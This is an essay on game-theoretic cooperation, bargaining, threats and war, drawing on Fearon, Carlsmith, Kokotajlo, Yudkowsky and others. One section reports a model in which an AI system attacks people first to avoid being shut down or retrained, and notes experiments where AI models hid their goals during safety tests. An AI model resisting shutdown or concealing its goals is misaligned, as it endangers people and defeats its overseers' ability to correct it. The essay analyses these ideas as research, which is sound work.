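The argument is much stronger when the agent gives up little by showing restraint and has a lot to lose. If it gives up 0.1 by showing restraint and would lose 100 if a stronger agent exploited it, h needs to be only 0.1 percent. So the argument may be enough to stop a powerful agent from destroying a weaker one for a trivial gain, but it is unlikely to stop a highly profitable conquest.

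The agents must also be uncertain of their rank. If everyone knows which agent is strongest, that agent has no stronger agent to fear and can exploit the others freely. The second-strongest then expects to be exploited however it behaves, so it has no reason for restraint either, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker agent in turn. Cooperation unravels as it does in a game with a known last round.

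Few powerful agents can be sure that they will stay dominant, which gives them a reason to cooperate. States gain and lose power, weak agents can form coalitions, and a victim may grow stronger than its former exploiter. But fear of being overtaken also gives powerful agents a reason to stop rivals from emerging, which could lead them to treat the weak more harshly.

Third parties also need to find out what happened. Other states can see an invasion, but an agent that destroys its victim may destroy the evidence too. Concern for reputation then protects the weak only where witnesses are likely. If a stronger agent could read dispositions directly, even unobserved cruelty would count against the agent responsible.

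The assumption that agents share a rule is the hardest to defend. If everyone expects the strong to exploit them whatever they do, exploiting the weak is also an equilibrium. Almost everyone might prefer a rule of sparing the weak, but that doesn't show that agents would converge on it. They would also have to agree on whom the rule protects. People might spare every creature they consider intelligent, then meet a stronger agent whose standard for intelligence excludes people. The rule also permits exploiting those who exploited others, so a strong agent can look for a past offense to justify exploiting a weaker one. There are other arguments for a shared rule, based on norms among distant civilizations, but an agent dealing with a weak neighbor today can't assume that one exists.

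### Caring about the weak

An agent that cares about others has a reason to cooperate even when it has no one stronger to fear. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to a hypothetical AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. Someone nice in this way who woke up among weaker aliens, and could safely kill them all, would have a reason to spare them simply because the aliens don't want to die.

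Suppose a strong agent cares about a weaker one, and values each point the weaker one gets at w points of its own. With the textbook payoffs, exploitation is worth 5 to the strong agent and restraint is worth 3 + 3w, so it will hold back if w is at least two thirds, the same value that h needed in the argument from ranks. If it would give up 0.1 points by holding back, and the victim would otherwise lose 100, a weight of 0.001 is enough. Even slight concern can therefore stop an agent from doing great harm for a small gain, including when nobody is watching and nobody stronger exists.

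Much of what Carlsmith means by niceness is respecting boundaries. He doesn't want an agent to adopt everyone else's preferences, because some people are sadists. He imagines a group of people who are kind and law-abiding but spend their money on paperclips. Others may find this a waste, but that doesn't entitle them to take the group's property. Others may defend themselves if the group attacks, intervene to stop serious abuse such as torture, and compete peacefully with the group for unowned resources. Such boundaries can protect the weak better than giving their preferences a small weight, which a large enough gain to the strong would outweigh.

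Niceness also has practical benefits, which may be one reason people came to value it. Secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go to conflict, and free and tolerant societies attract people. Carlsmith suggests that this attraction helps explain why many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. But he asks whether such benefits would survive a large shift in power, such as one toward advanced AI systems. If they didn't, an agent that had been nice only to get them would have no reason to continue, while one that cared about others still would.

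Argument alone may not make an agent care about others. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks niceness is a contingent trait of humans, or at least of evolved creatures, and that AI systems won't have it by default in any form people would like. A weak agent can still appeal to a stronger one's interests, but where those interests favor exploitation, the weaker agent's safety depends on what the stronger one happens to value.

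## Why do capable agents still fight when a deal would be better for both?

A strong agent can take what it wants from a victim that can't hurt it. When two agents can hurt each other, a fight harms both, so some deal should be better for both. Yet states have often gone to war even when their leaders understood the harm it would do.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most explanations of war overlook this puzzle. Historians often describe a war as a gamble that leaders thought was worth the losses. But those leaders should still prefer to get the same result without the losses. The lack of a world government lets states fight, but it doesn't explain why they fail to settle first.

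### The bargaining range

Fearon models war as a costly lottery. Suppose two states, North and South, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. If they fight, North has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to North and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to South. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives North between 0.5 and 0.7, since South would then keep more than 0.3.

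This set of splits is the bargaining range. If p is North's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war to North and South as fractions of the prize's value, the range for North's share runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂. Its width is the sum of the two costs. If the same war were fought over a territory worth ten times as much, each cost would be 0.01 of the prize and the range would cover only 2 percent of it. The range also depends on power rather than fairness. If North's chance of winning rose to 0.9 at the original costs, South could expect at most a fifth of the territory.

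The range is wider when the sides want different things. In his essay on compromise for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines two groups competing for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each group has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the diversity of species. If the welfarists mainly reduce insect populations and keep some of every species, each side might get about 60 for certain.

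Satiable goals also widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, even when they want the same thing. If an agent values a share x of the prize at √x, each extra piece adds less than the one before. A sure half is worth 0.71 to that agent, while an even chance of everything is worth only 0.5. The table shows which shares for North both sides would accept instead of war if North's chance of winning is 0.6.

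| Value of a share x | If war costs each side 0.1 | If war costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| √x (satiable goals) | 0.25 to 0.91 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| x (linear goals) | 0.5 to 0.7 | Only 0.6 |
| x² (increasing returns) | None | None |

Tomasik's example of a very satiable goal is a person who wants just one immortal copy of herself. A tiny share of the universe's resources would satisfy her, so a deal could raise her chance of success from slim to nearly certain. A deal saves agents with linear goals only the resources they would have lost by fighting, unless they can also trade. A paperclip maker might give up stars in return for planets rich in iron.

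Agents with increasing returns to resources would rather gamble on getting everything than share. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build a single giant brain, whose value grows with the square of its size. Half the available matter would give it only a quarter of the possible value. He thinks such agents are rare. Even they could avoid a war by drawing lots for everything, if the loser would accept the result.

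### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose North puts its chance of winning at 0.8, South puts North's chance at 0.4, and each side expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. North won't accept less than 0.7 of the territory. South thinks its own chance is 0.6, so it won't accept less than 0.5. The two demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both. With these losses, a deal is impossible whenever North's estimate of its own chance exceeds South's estimate of it by more than 0.2.

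Fully rational leaders with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of how a war would go. If they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't, such as their military plans. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each also wants a better deal and so has a reason to exaggerate their strength. They may also have to hide their real advantages, because an enemy that knows about them can prepare.

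He illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War. In February 1904, Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have lost some of its advantage by explaining how it planned to win.

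War is possible even if both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose North has a 0.6 chance of winning but doesn't know whether war would cost South 0.05 or 0.3, which are equally likely. If North demands 0.65 of the territory, South will accept in either case. If North demands 0.9, South will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives North 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.5 to North the other half. That averages 0.7, which is more than the 0.65 North could get without risking war, so North does better by making the larger demand.

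South can't solve this by stating its cost, because it would claim a low cost even if the true one were high. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining, announcements that a side loses nothing by making don't reduce the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already told its ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

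States can make their warnings more credible by mobilizing troops or making public pledges that would be embarrassing to break. But these steps make war more likely if the other side doesn't give way, and two states may make pledges that can't both be kept. An agent that expects to bargain again in similar circumstances has the safer option of building a reputation for honest warnings, which requires it not to bluff even when a bluff would work. A trusted mediator can also sometimes help.

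The evidence that private information causes wars is mixed. Fearon notes that leaders in a crisis often change their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. But if private information about military strength mattered much, leaders should also become less confident of victory when the opponent stands firm, and Fearon knew of no clear case of this happening. Disagreements about strength may come more from poor judgment than from private information. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

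### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides with no secrets can still fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a deal. Suppose the territory is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles who owns it in both. North's chance of winning is 0.7 now but will fall to 0.3 in the second period. If North fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If North waits, the most South can give it now is the whole territory, which is worth 1. In the second period, North would get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a war, so if South makes the offer, it need not offer more than that. North therefore gets at most 1.2 by waiting, so it attacks.

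Both sides would prefer a binding deal to war. If North got 0.7 of the territory in each period, it would have 1.4 in total and South would have 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. But once South is stronger, it can demand new terms and North will have to accept them. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

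A large decline is more dangerous than a small one. In this example, North would have no reason to attack if its chance in the second period were at least 0.4, so South could avoid the war by giving up some of its future strength. By Fearon's interpretation, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains so that the rivals had less reason to attack. But a rising side may not want to limit itself. Tomasik, for instance, expects the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow, and does not want it to settle early for what it could win at its present strength.

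The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk war, but at first they hoped Russia would let Austria have its way in Serbia.

The same problem can arise when a concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that, according to Fearon, both had wanted to avoid. A cooperative agent making a concession to avoid a fight should therefore try to offer something that won't help the other side in a later one, such as money or trade.

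### Prizes that nobody can split

Some disputes seem impossible to settle by compromise because the thing at stake is hard to divide. The immediate cause of the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts this explanation of war in principle but doubts that it often applies, because states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When leaders can't use such methods, the reason is more often domestic politics than the nature of what is in dispute.

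People may also reject a deal that looks reasonable because it conflicts with their values. Tomasik cites research on sacred values, such as attachment to a holy site. Offering people money to compromise on such a value can make them less willing to do so, though they may agree if the other side also gives up something it holds sacred.

Powell (2006) argues that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war and that the underlying difficulty is commitment. For example, North and South could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with North given a 60 percent chance of winning. These are the same odds as in a war, without the costs. But if South lost the draw, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it would fight unless something made it keep to the result.

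### Striking first

Fearon uses two gunslingers to illustrate states that gain by attacking first. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate later.

Suppose that North wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if South does, and that each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. North will attack if it has less than 0.6 of the territory, and South will attack if North has more, so only a split that gives North exactly 0.6 prevents war. If the gap between North's two chances of winning is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, no split prevents it. If defenders have the advantage instead, and North's chances are 0.5 when it attacks and 0.7 when it defends, any share for North between 0.4 and 0.8 is stable. Defense may be even easier between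 civilizations separated by great distances.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but their countries had the same weapons before that July and were at peace. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which leaves less room for errors about the other side's strength or resolve.

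Fear can lead to war even if neither side would gain by a surprise attack, a problem known as the Hobbesian trap. Suppose that each side gets 3 from peace, 2 from attacking a peaceful neighbor, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the neighbor attacks. Staying peaceful is better as long as the chance that the neighbor attacks is below one half. If the victim of a one-sided attack loses 100 instead of getting 0, staying peaceful is better only if that chance is below about 1 percent. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, so it may attack merely because it thinks the other is afraid.

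The economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily reassure each other by talking, and cites an earlier argument by Powell that no such spiral occurs between rational adversaries. Fearon's view is convincing if both sides know that neither wants to attack. But if each sees even a small chance that the other is an aggressor, talking may not be enough, and they may need to take a step that an aggressor would be less willing to take, such as Gorbachev's troop cuts.

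### Choosing how much to arm

All these examples take the two sides' strength as given, but *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose theirs. In each period, both countries decide at the same time how much to spend on arms, see what the other has bought, and then decide whether to attack. A war ends the game, and the winner takes part of the loser's future income. The countries can't make binding agreements.

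If war is costly enough, neither country ever attacks. If it costs very little, they fight even when evenly matched, to avoid the expense of arming in future. At intermediate costs, every equilibrium has some chance of war in each period, apart from a fragile special case. Even a 2 percent chance per period would leave peace only a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 periods.

Peace can't be certain at these costs because each country would be tempted to save money. If both had equal forces and never fought, either could cut its spending slightly without provoking an attack, since the attacker would lose more from a war than it gained from so small an advantage. So the countries vary their spending unpredictably. A country is sometimes a "dove", which spends little and may be attacked, and sometimes a "hawk", which spends heavily and attacks doves. It can also choose a "deterrent" force in between,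 which is strong enough to discourage a hawk but too weak to gain from attacking a dove.

In the model, war becomes less likely when arms become more effective or cheaper, because the countries are more likely to choose forces that offset each other. If the countries sometimes get a chance to sign a binding settlement after arming, peace becomes more likely overall. But their forces also become more unequal, so war is more likely when no settlement is available. The countries may even be worse off on average, because they spend more on arms to strengthen their bargaining positions.

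Jackson and Morelli report that data on conflicts from 1816 to 2000 fit these predictions about settlement, but this is weak support because much else changed over those years. The result also depends on timing. In a 1993 model by Powell, countries take turns arming, so each can respond to the other's latest choice, and they reach a lasting stalemate without war.

A more important limit for a cooperative default is that countries in the model can't base their choice of arms on how the other country behaved earlier. This assumption rules out reciprocity, so the model doesn't show that war is unavoidable between countries that reward each other's restraint.

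### Humans and capable AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical conflict between people and AI systems. The systems have some goals people don't share, can reason strategically, and might win a fight but can't be sure of it. Under current law, an AI system is property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it. The owner has a strong incentive to do so, since a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 percent.

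A system that expects people to shut it down has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to act before the system does. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs multiplied by a thousand. Threatening to punish the system doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

One option is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. With textbook payoffs, people would get 5 and the system 0 if they exploited it and it didn't resist. Suppose the right moves an amount t from people to the system in that case. The system will obey rather than fight only if t is more than 1. People will prefer exploiting the system to leaving it alone only if t is less than 2, and if they did leave it alone, it would do better to attack. A peaceful equilibrium therefore exists if t is between 1 and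 2, but people still exploit the system in that equilibrium. If the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent is 3.999 instead of 5, no value of t works.

Such rights also aren't very credible, because people would gain by taking them back. If AI systems were becoming more powerful, people would have the same reason North had to strike early.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs. A contract not to attack would be useless, since after a successful attack nobody might be left to bring a lawsuit. But courts could enforce ordinary trades, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each trade benefits both sides, and an attacker would lose the benefits of all future trades.

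If future trade is worth G to each side and any attack ends it, peace is worth 3 + G, compared with 5 from attacking a peaceful opponent. Neither side is then tempted to attack if G is more than 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade worth a little over 0.2 a round is enough. This deterrent doesn't rely on the victim retaliating, so it avoids part of the gunslingers' problem.

But trade doesn't protect a side that expects an attack. With these payoffs, a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets 0, but it would get 1 if it attacked too. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a Hobbesian trap. If G is 10, a side should stay peaceful unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 89 percent. If the victim of an attack loses 100, that limit falls to about 7 percent. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even when courts can't restrain the two sides by force, the law could help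 them coordinate by giving both the same expectations.

Trade also has to be worth more to the attacker than what it could seize. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain useful trading partners even if AI systems become better at every task, because a system whose time is very valuable gains by leaving less valuable work to people. But that work may be worth less than the land and energy people use, which an attacker could take. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, though they expect that category to be broad. They accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might not need anything from people.

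Growing AI power is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids it because both sides gain. But North and South would both have gained from peace too, and North still attacked because it couldn't count on its share. North would have had no reason to fight if it could have kept an extra 0.1 in the second period. Trade could supply that, but only while the stronger side obeyed the courts. Contract rights might also help AI systems gain power. Salib and Goldstein reply that the rights would reduce conflict on balance, and that the law could punish a system with property for fraud or violence because it would have something to lose.

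Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs and that treating all people as a single player is a simplification. The simplification matters because a company that shuts down its AI system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Conflict would therefore be more likely if companies made the decision than if everyone at risk did. They also say that it might be wise to forbid such systems until developers can make them safe, but they see many obstacles to a ban.

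Their basic model also assumes that both sides know the payoffs, but Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models hid their goals during safety tests. If people can't tell what a system wants or how strong it is, they face the same problem as the Russians in 1904, and the system may have good reasons not to tell them.

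## How should a cooperative agent respond to threats?

Two sides can end up fighting because they hide their strength or can't guarantee that they'll keep a deal. One side can also create the danger on purpose by threatening to start a fight unless it gets what it wants.

### What counts as a threat

An agent makes a threat when it says it will harm the other side, at some loss to itself, unless the other side concedes. Suppose South demands a payment of 10 from North and says that it will otherwise bombard North's main port. North would lose 50 from the bombardment and South would lose 5. South gains nothing from the destruction itself, so it would have no reason to attack if it weren't trying to get the payment.

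A warning describes what the speaker would do anyway. A bank may tell a homeowner that it will repossess the house if the mortgage payments stop. This isn't a threat in the sense used here, because repossession gets the bank its money back. Saying that you will stop cooperating after a betrayal isn't a threat either, since a player in the prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting against a defector. In hard bargaining, a side will deal only on terms that favor it. If South won't sell its grain for less than 10, North is no worse off than if South had never offered any.

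These distinctions depend on a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the demand, and people disagree about baselines. In 2012 the US Supreme Court considered a law expanding Medicaid, a health insurance program for people with low incomes that states run partly with federal money. States that refused the expansion could lose all their federal Medicaid funds, including those they already received. The Court took the existing funds as the baseline and found the condition coercive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed, arguing that Congress could have abolished the old program and then offered the states the larger one.

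The ultimatum game raises the same difficulty. A proposer suggests how to split 10, and if the responder rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who vows to reject any offer below 5 is vowing to harm both the proposer and itself. This is a threat if the proposer is entitled to decide the split, but hard bargaining if neither player is entitled to anything without the other's consent. So an agent can't have a policy on threats without some view of what each side is entitled to.

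### Always yielding and never yielding

If North always pays, South gets 10 just by making a threat. It can repeat the threat next year, and other states can do the same. If North instead pays with probability y, and South always carries out its threat when North refuses, the threat earns South 10y − 5(1 − y) on average, which is positive only if y is above one third. If South knows that North refuses more than two thirds of the time, it does better to leave North alone.

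A policy of never paying is an even clearer deterrent, but it works only on threateners that know about it and can still change course. South may wrongly think that North is bluffing, or may already have committed itself, for instance by building a system that fires automatically unless the money arrives. North then loses 50 when it could have lost 10. Since North loses five times as much from an attack as from a payment, refusing is better only if it prevents more than 80 percent of threats. A state that could not survive a single attack would need refusal to prevent nearly all threats. Surrogate goals have been proposed as a different way to limit the damage, by deflecting threats toward something that matters less.

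If North made an exception for threateners that can no longer back down, South would gain by handing control of its weapons to an automatic system. To avoid rewarding this, North has to respond to the system exactly as it would to South. It can still avoid natural dangers, such as a falling rock, because nobody created them to win a concession. The drawback is that North will suffer some attacks from systems set up before their builders knew how North would respond.

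### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether someone's malice created their present options. He argues that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, but they also give in to credible threats themselves, since by that point yielding has the better consequences. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. For example, a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if that would invite more bullying. But this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little.

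The agent that commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has no better choice than to swerve. In Kokotajlo's account, the order in which agents learn about each other matters, not clock time. An agent that studies its rival may discover a commitment it has to adapt to, so it has a reason to commit before looking and leave the rival to adapt. Both agents would be better off if both thought for longer, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought.

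Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide a prize worth 100. Each can lock in a demand for 60 percent before either can verify the other's commitment. If both lock in that demand, they fight and each ends up with 20.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B has locked in its demand. A expects 60 − 40q from locking in and 50 − 10q from staying flexible, so it locks in if q is below one third. If each agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other has locked in, both lock in and both get 20, even though each calculated correctly. If A could have proved its commitment before B made one, B would have settled for 40. If the proof comes after B has committed, the agents learn that they are going to fight but can no longer avoid it.

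The prospect of a worse fight deters some commitments. If both agents got nothing from fighting, A would lock in only if q, the chance that its rival locks in, were below one fifth. Staying flexible also protects an agent, since it then never gets less than 40. But a rival that is sure the agent will stay flexible will take 60 every time.

Agents that can read each other's programs don't necessarily escape the problem. Two FairBots can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because both want the same alternative to mutual defection. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) points out that agents in a bargaining problem may insist on different alternatives to conflict. More capable agents should find it easier to carry out an agreed plan, but not necessarily to agree on one, because their rivals may be more capable too.

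Kokotajlo is mainly concerned about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as people's. He imagines two such systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. Each adopts a slightly different formal standard of fair division, so when they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying and they go to war.

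One objection is that people rarely make brutal threats or fight costly battles over them. Kokotajlo replies that people do make such threats, especially where no authority can stop them. He adds that software could make devastating commitments by changing its code, could prove more easily that it had made them, and might be harder to retaliate against. As an example of the danger of commitment, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it. But he presents the argument tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

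### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed accepting unfair demands with some probability, rather than always yielding or always refusing. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains this with an ultimatum game in which the fair split of 10 is 5 each. If the proposer claims 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, which is worse than claiming the fair share. For larger claims, the responder lowers the probability enough that the proposer's expected share falls slightly further.

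The table rounds each acceptance rate up to the limit at which the proposer would break even.

| Proposer's claim | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A responder that rejected every unfair claim would waste the whole 10 each time. The rule protects it from exploitation while wasting much less. Yudkowsky insists that the purpose isn't to retaliate, since the proposer may have made an honest mistake about what is fair. The responder destroys only as much as it must to keep the proposer from gaining by making unfair claims.

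An employee at a financial technology company tried a version of this before a year-end review. The employee told the boss that they would certainly stay after the highest rating, but that the probability would be 90 percent after an average one, 70 percent after a below-average one and 50 percent if put on a performance improvement plan. The employee was rated average, rolled a ten-sided die to decide, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll or ask for proof that it was fair. Rivals would need such proof, because a responder could otherwise announce an acceptance rate of five sixths and then accept or reject as it liked. A commenter also warned that in most workplaces announcing odds like these would look like a nasty game and damage trust.

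The rule also works only if a rejection is final. Suppose the proposer claims 9 and, if the responder rejects that, offers an even split. It can expect 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 ≈ 7.2, which is more than the 5 it would get by offering an even split first. The responder could refuse to consider a second offer, but it would then miss deals that became possible for legitimate reasons, such as new information about the prize's value.

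When a rejection leads to war, the responder needs to reject far less often. If war leaves each side with −100, rejecting slightly more than one in 106 claims of 6 is enough to make them unprofitable. The average waste is still about 2, and the responder has to accept a nearly 1 percent chance of war over a single point.

Under the rule, North would meet South's demand for 10 slightly less than a third of the time. Once South has made the threat, North's average loss is about 37, less than the 50 it loses by never paying but much more than the 10 it loses by always paying. North also needs to know how much South would lose by attacking. If that loss were 1 instead of 5, North would have to pay less than one time in 11, so an agent that overestimated the threatener's loss would pay too often and make threats profitable.

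### When each side has its own idea of fairness

So far nobody has disputed the responder's idea of a fair split. Now suppose each player sincerely believes it deserves 6 out of 10. The proposer claims 6, but the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4. The responder therefore accepts with a probability just under 4/6, and on average about a third of the prize is wasted.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested a way to waste less. Each side lists the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome gives the other side slightly less and the side making the list less still, for example 100 each, then 99 for the other side and 98 for itself. The two sides settle where their lists meet. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes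 in which it doesn't feel exploited.

If each player thinks it deserves 6 from a prize of 10, the lists meet where each gets just under 4. Each gets slightly less than the 4 that the other considers its fair share, so neither profits from a self-serving idea of fairness. The table compares the average waste from that prize under the two methods.

| What each side thinks it deserves | Waste from probabilistic acceptance | Waste where the lists meet |
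|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 6 |

Both methods work reasonably well for small disagreements and badly for large ones. Large disagreements seem more likely between states or AI systems than in a game about dividing 10, because the sides may also disagree about what is being divided and how much each contributed.

DiGiovanni adds that a side may refuse to use the lists. Suppose an aggressive AI system expects a friendlier one to back down rather than fight. If the aggressive system agreed to use the lists, the friendly one would have less to fear and might demand more, so the aggressive system refuses. The friendly one could promise not to raise its demand, but that promise is hard to verify, because doing so requires knowing what it would have demanded without the lists.

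### Would rational agents find a way out?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly when someone appears committed. If another agent demands 6 out of 10, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, and the other agent can't gain more by committing earlier. He had long doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other would have to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he recommended being just as suspicious of commitment races. He conceded that he was describing properties a solution should have and didn't know how to derive one.

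DiGiovanni argues that a policy of making fair demands and sometimes rejecting unfair ones solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. The first is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt it. But agents may have to make such decisions before they become very capable. Even if they share a theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or start with different beliefs. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

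The other assumption is that the opponent will look at the policy and choose the best response to it. An agent that rejects unfair demands deliberately doesn't adjust to its opponent's commitments, so that the opponent can't exploit it. The opponent may refuse to adjust to the agent's policy for the same reason.

In the ultimatum game, the best rule for a responder depends on the mix of proposers. Suppose some proposers claim 6 out of 10 whatever the responder does, and the rest make whichever claim earns them the most given the responder's rule. Yudkowsky's rule earns the responder 3.33 from the first group and 5 from the second. Accepting every claim up to 6 and rejecting the rest would earn 4 from everyone, so Yudkowsky's rule is better as long as the first group makes up less than 60 percent of proposers. DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, since more agents will accept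 fair ones, and thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to being confident about it.

Some people expect advanced agents to avoid the problem by being updateless, which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts. In the usual example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

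Updateless choice makes an agent less likely to give in to threats. Before North knows whether South will threaten it, it may well prefer a policy of refusing, and if it is updateless, it will stick to that policy once the threat arrives. But if South is updateless too, it may prefer, before it knows how North will respond, to make the threat whatever North's policy is and carry it out if North refuses. An updateless agent can still learn about its rival, but it decides in advance which facts will affect its choice. If the rival's demand is one of those facts, the rival gains influence over it.

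DiGiovanni concludes that two updateless agents are basically back in a game of Chicken in which both move at once. In the example of the 60 percent demands, each would lock in its demand if it initially estimated q at 20 percent, and would keep to it after learning that the other had done the same. In a more open-minded form of updatelessness, the agent asks what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could correct a commitment made in ignorance, for example by an agent that had never considered another reasonable standard of fairness. But it doesn't remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demand.

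### Fairness among learning agents

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train AI systems separately and give them different ideas of fairness. In one of the paper's games, two players each choose B or S and get nothing unless their choices match. The best outcome is different under each of three reasonable principles.

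| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3, 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for one match and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial principle would lead to the coin toss. The principles lead to different answers because the two players' positions are asymmetrical, as they usually are between states or companies.

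Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games and then paired agents that had not trained together. In two games with a single obvious form of cooperation, one of them the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs typically cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse than training partners when both agents followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the more complex of these games, some agents mistook a different idea of fairness for betrayal and punished it, so reciprocity can lead to conflict even when both agents are trying to be fair.

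To prevent this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. The agent first checks whether its partner is merely following another principle. If so, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only what it classes as real defection. In the B-or-S game, coordination then failed only between agents whose sets had no principle in common. The method relied on assumptions that rivals may not satisfy, including full knowledge of each other's payoffs and a list of principles written in advance.

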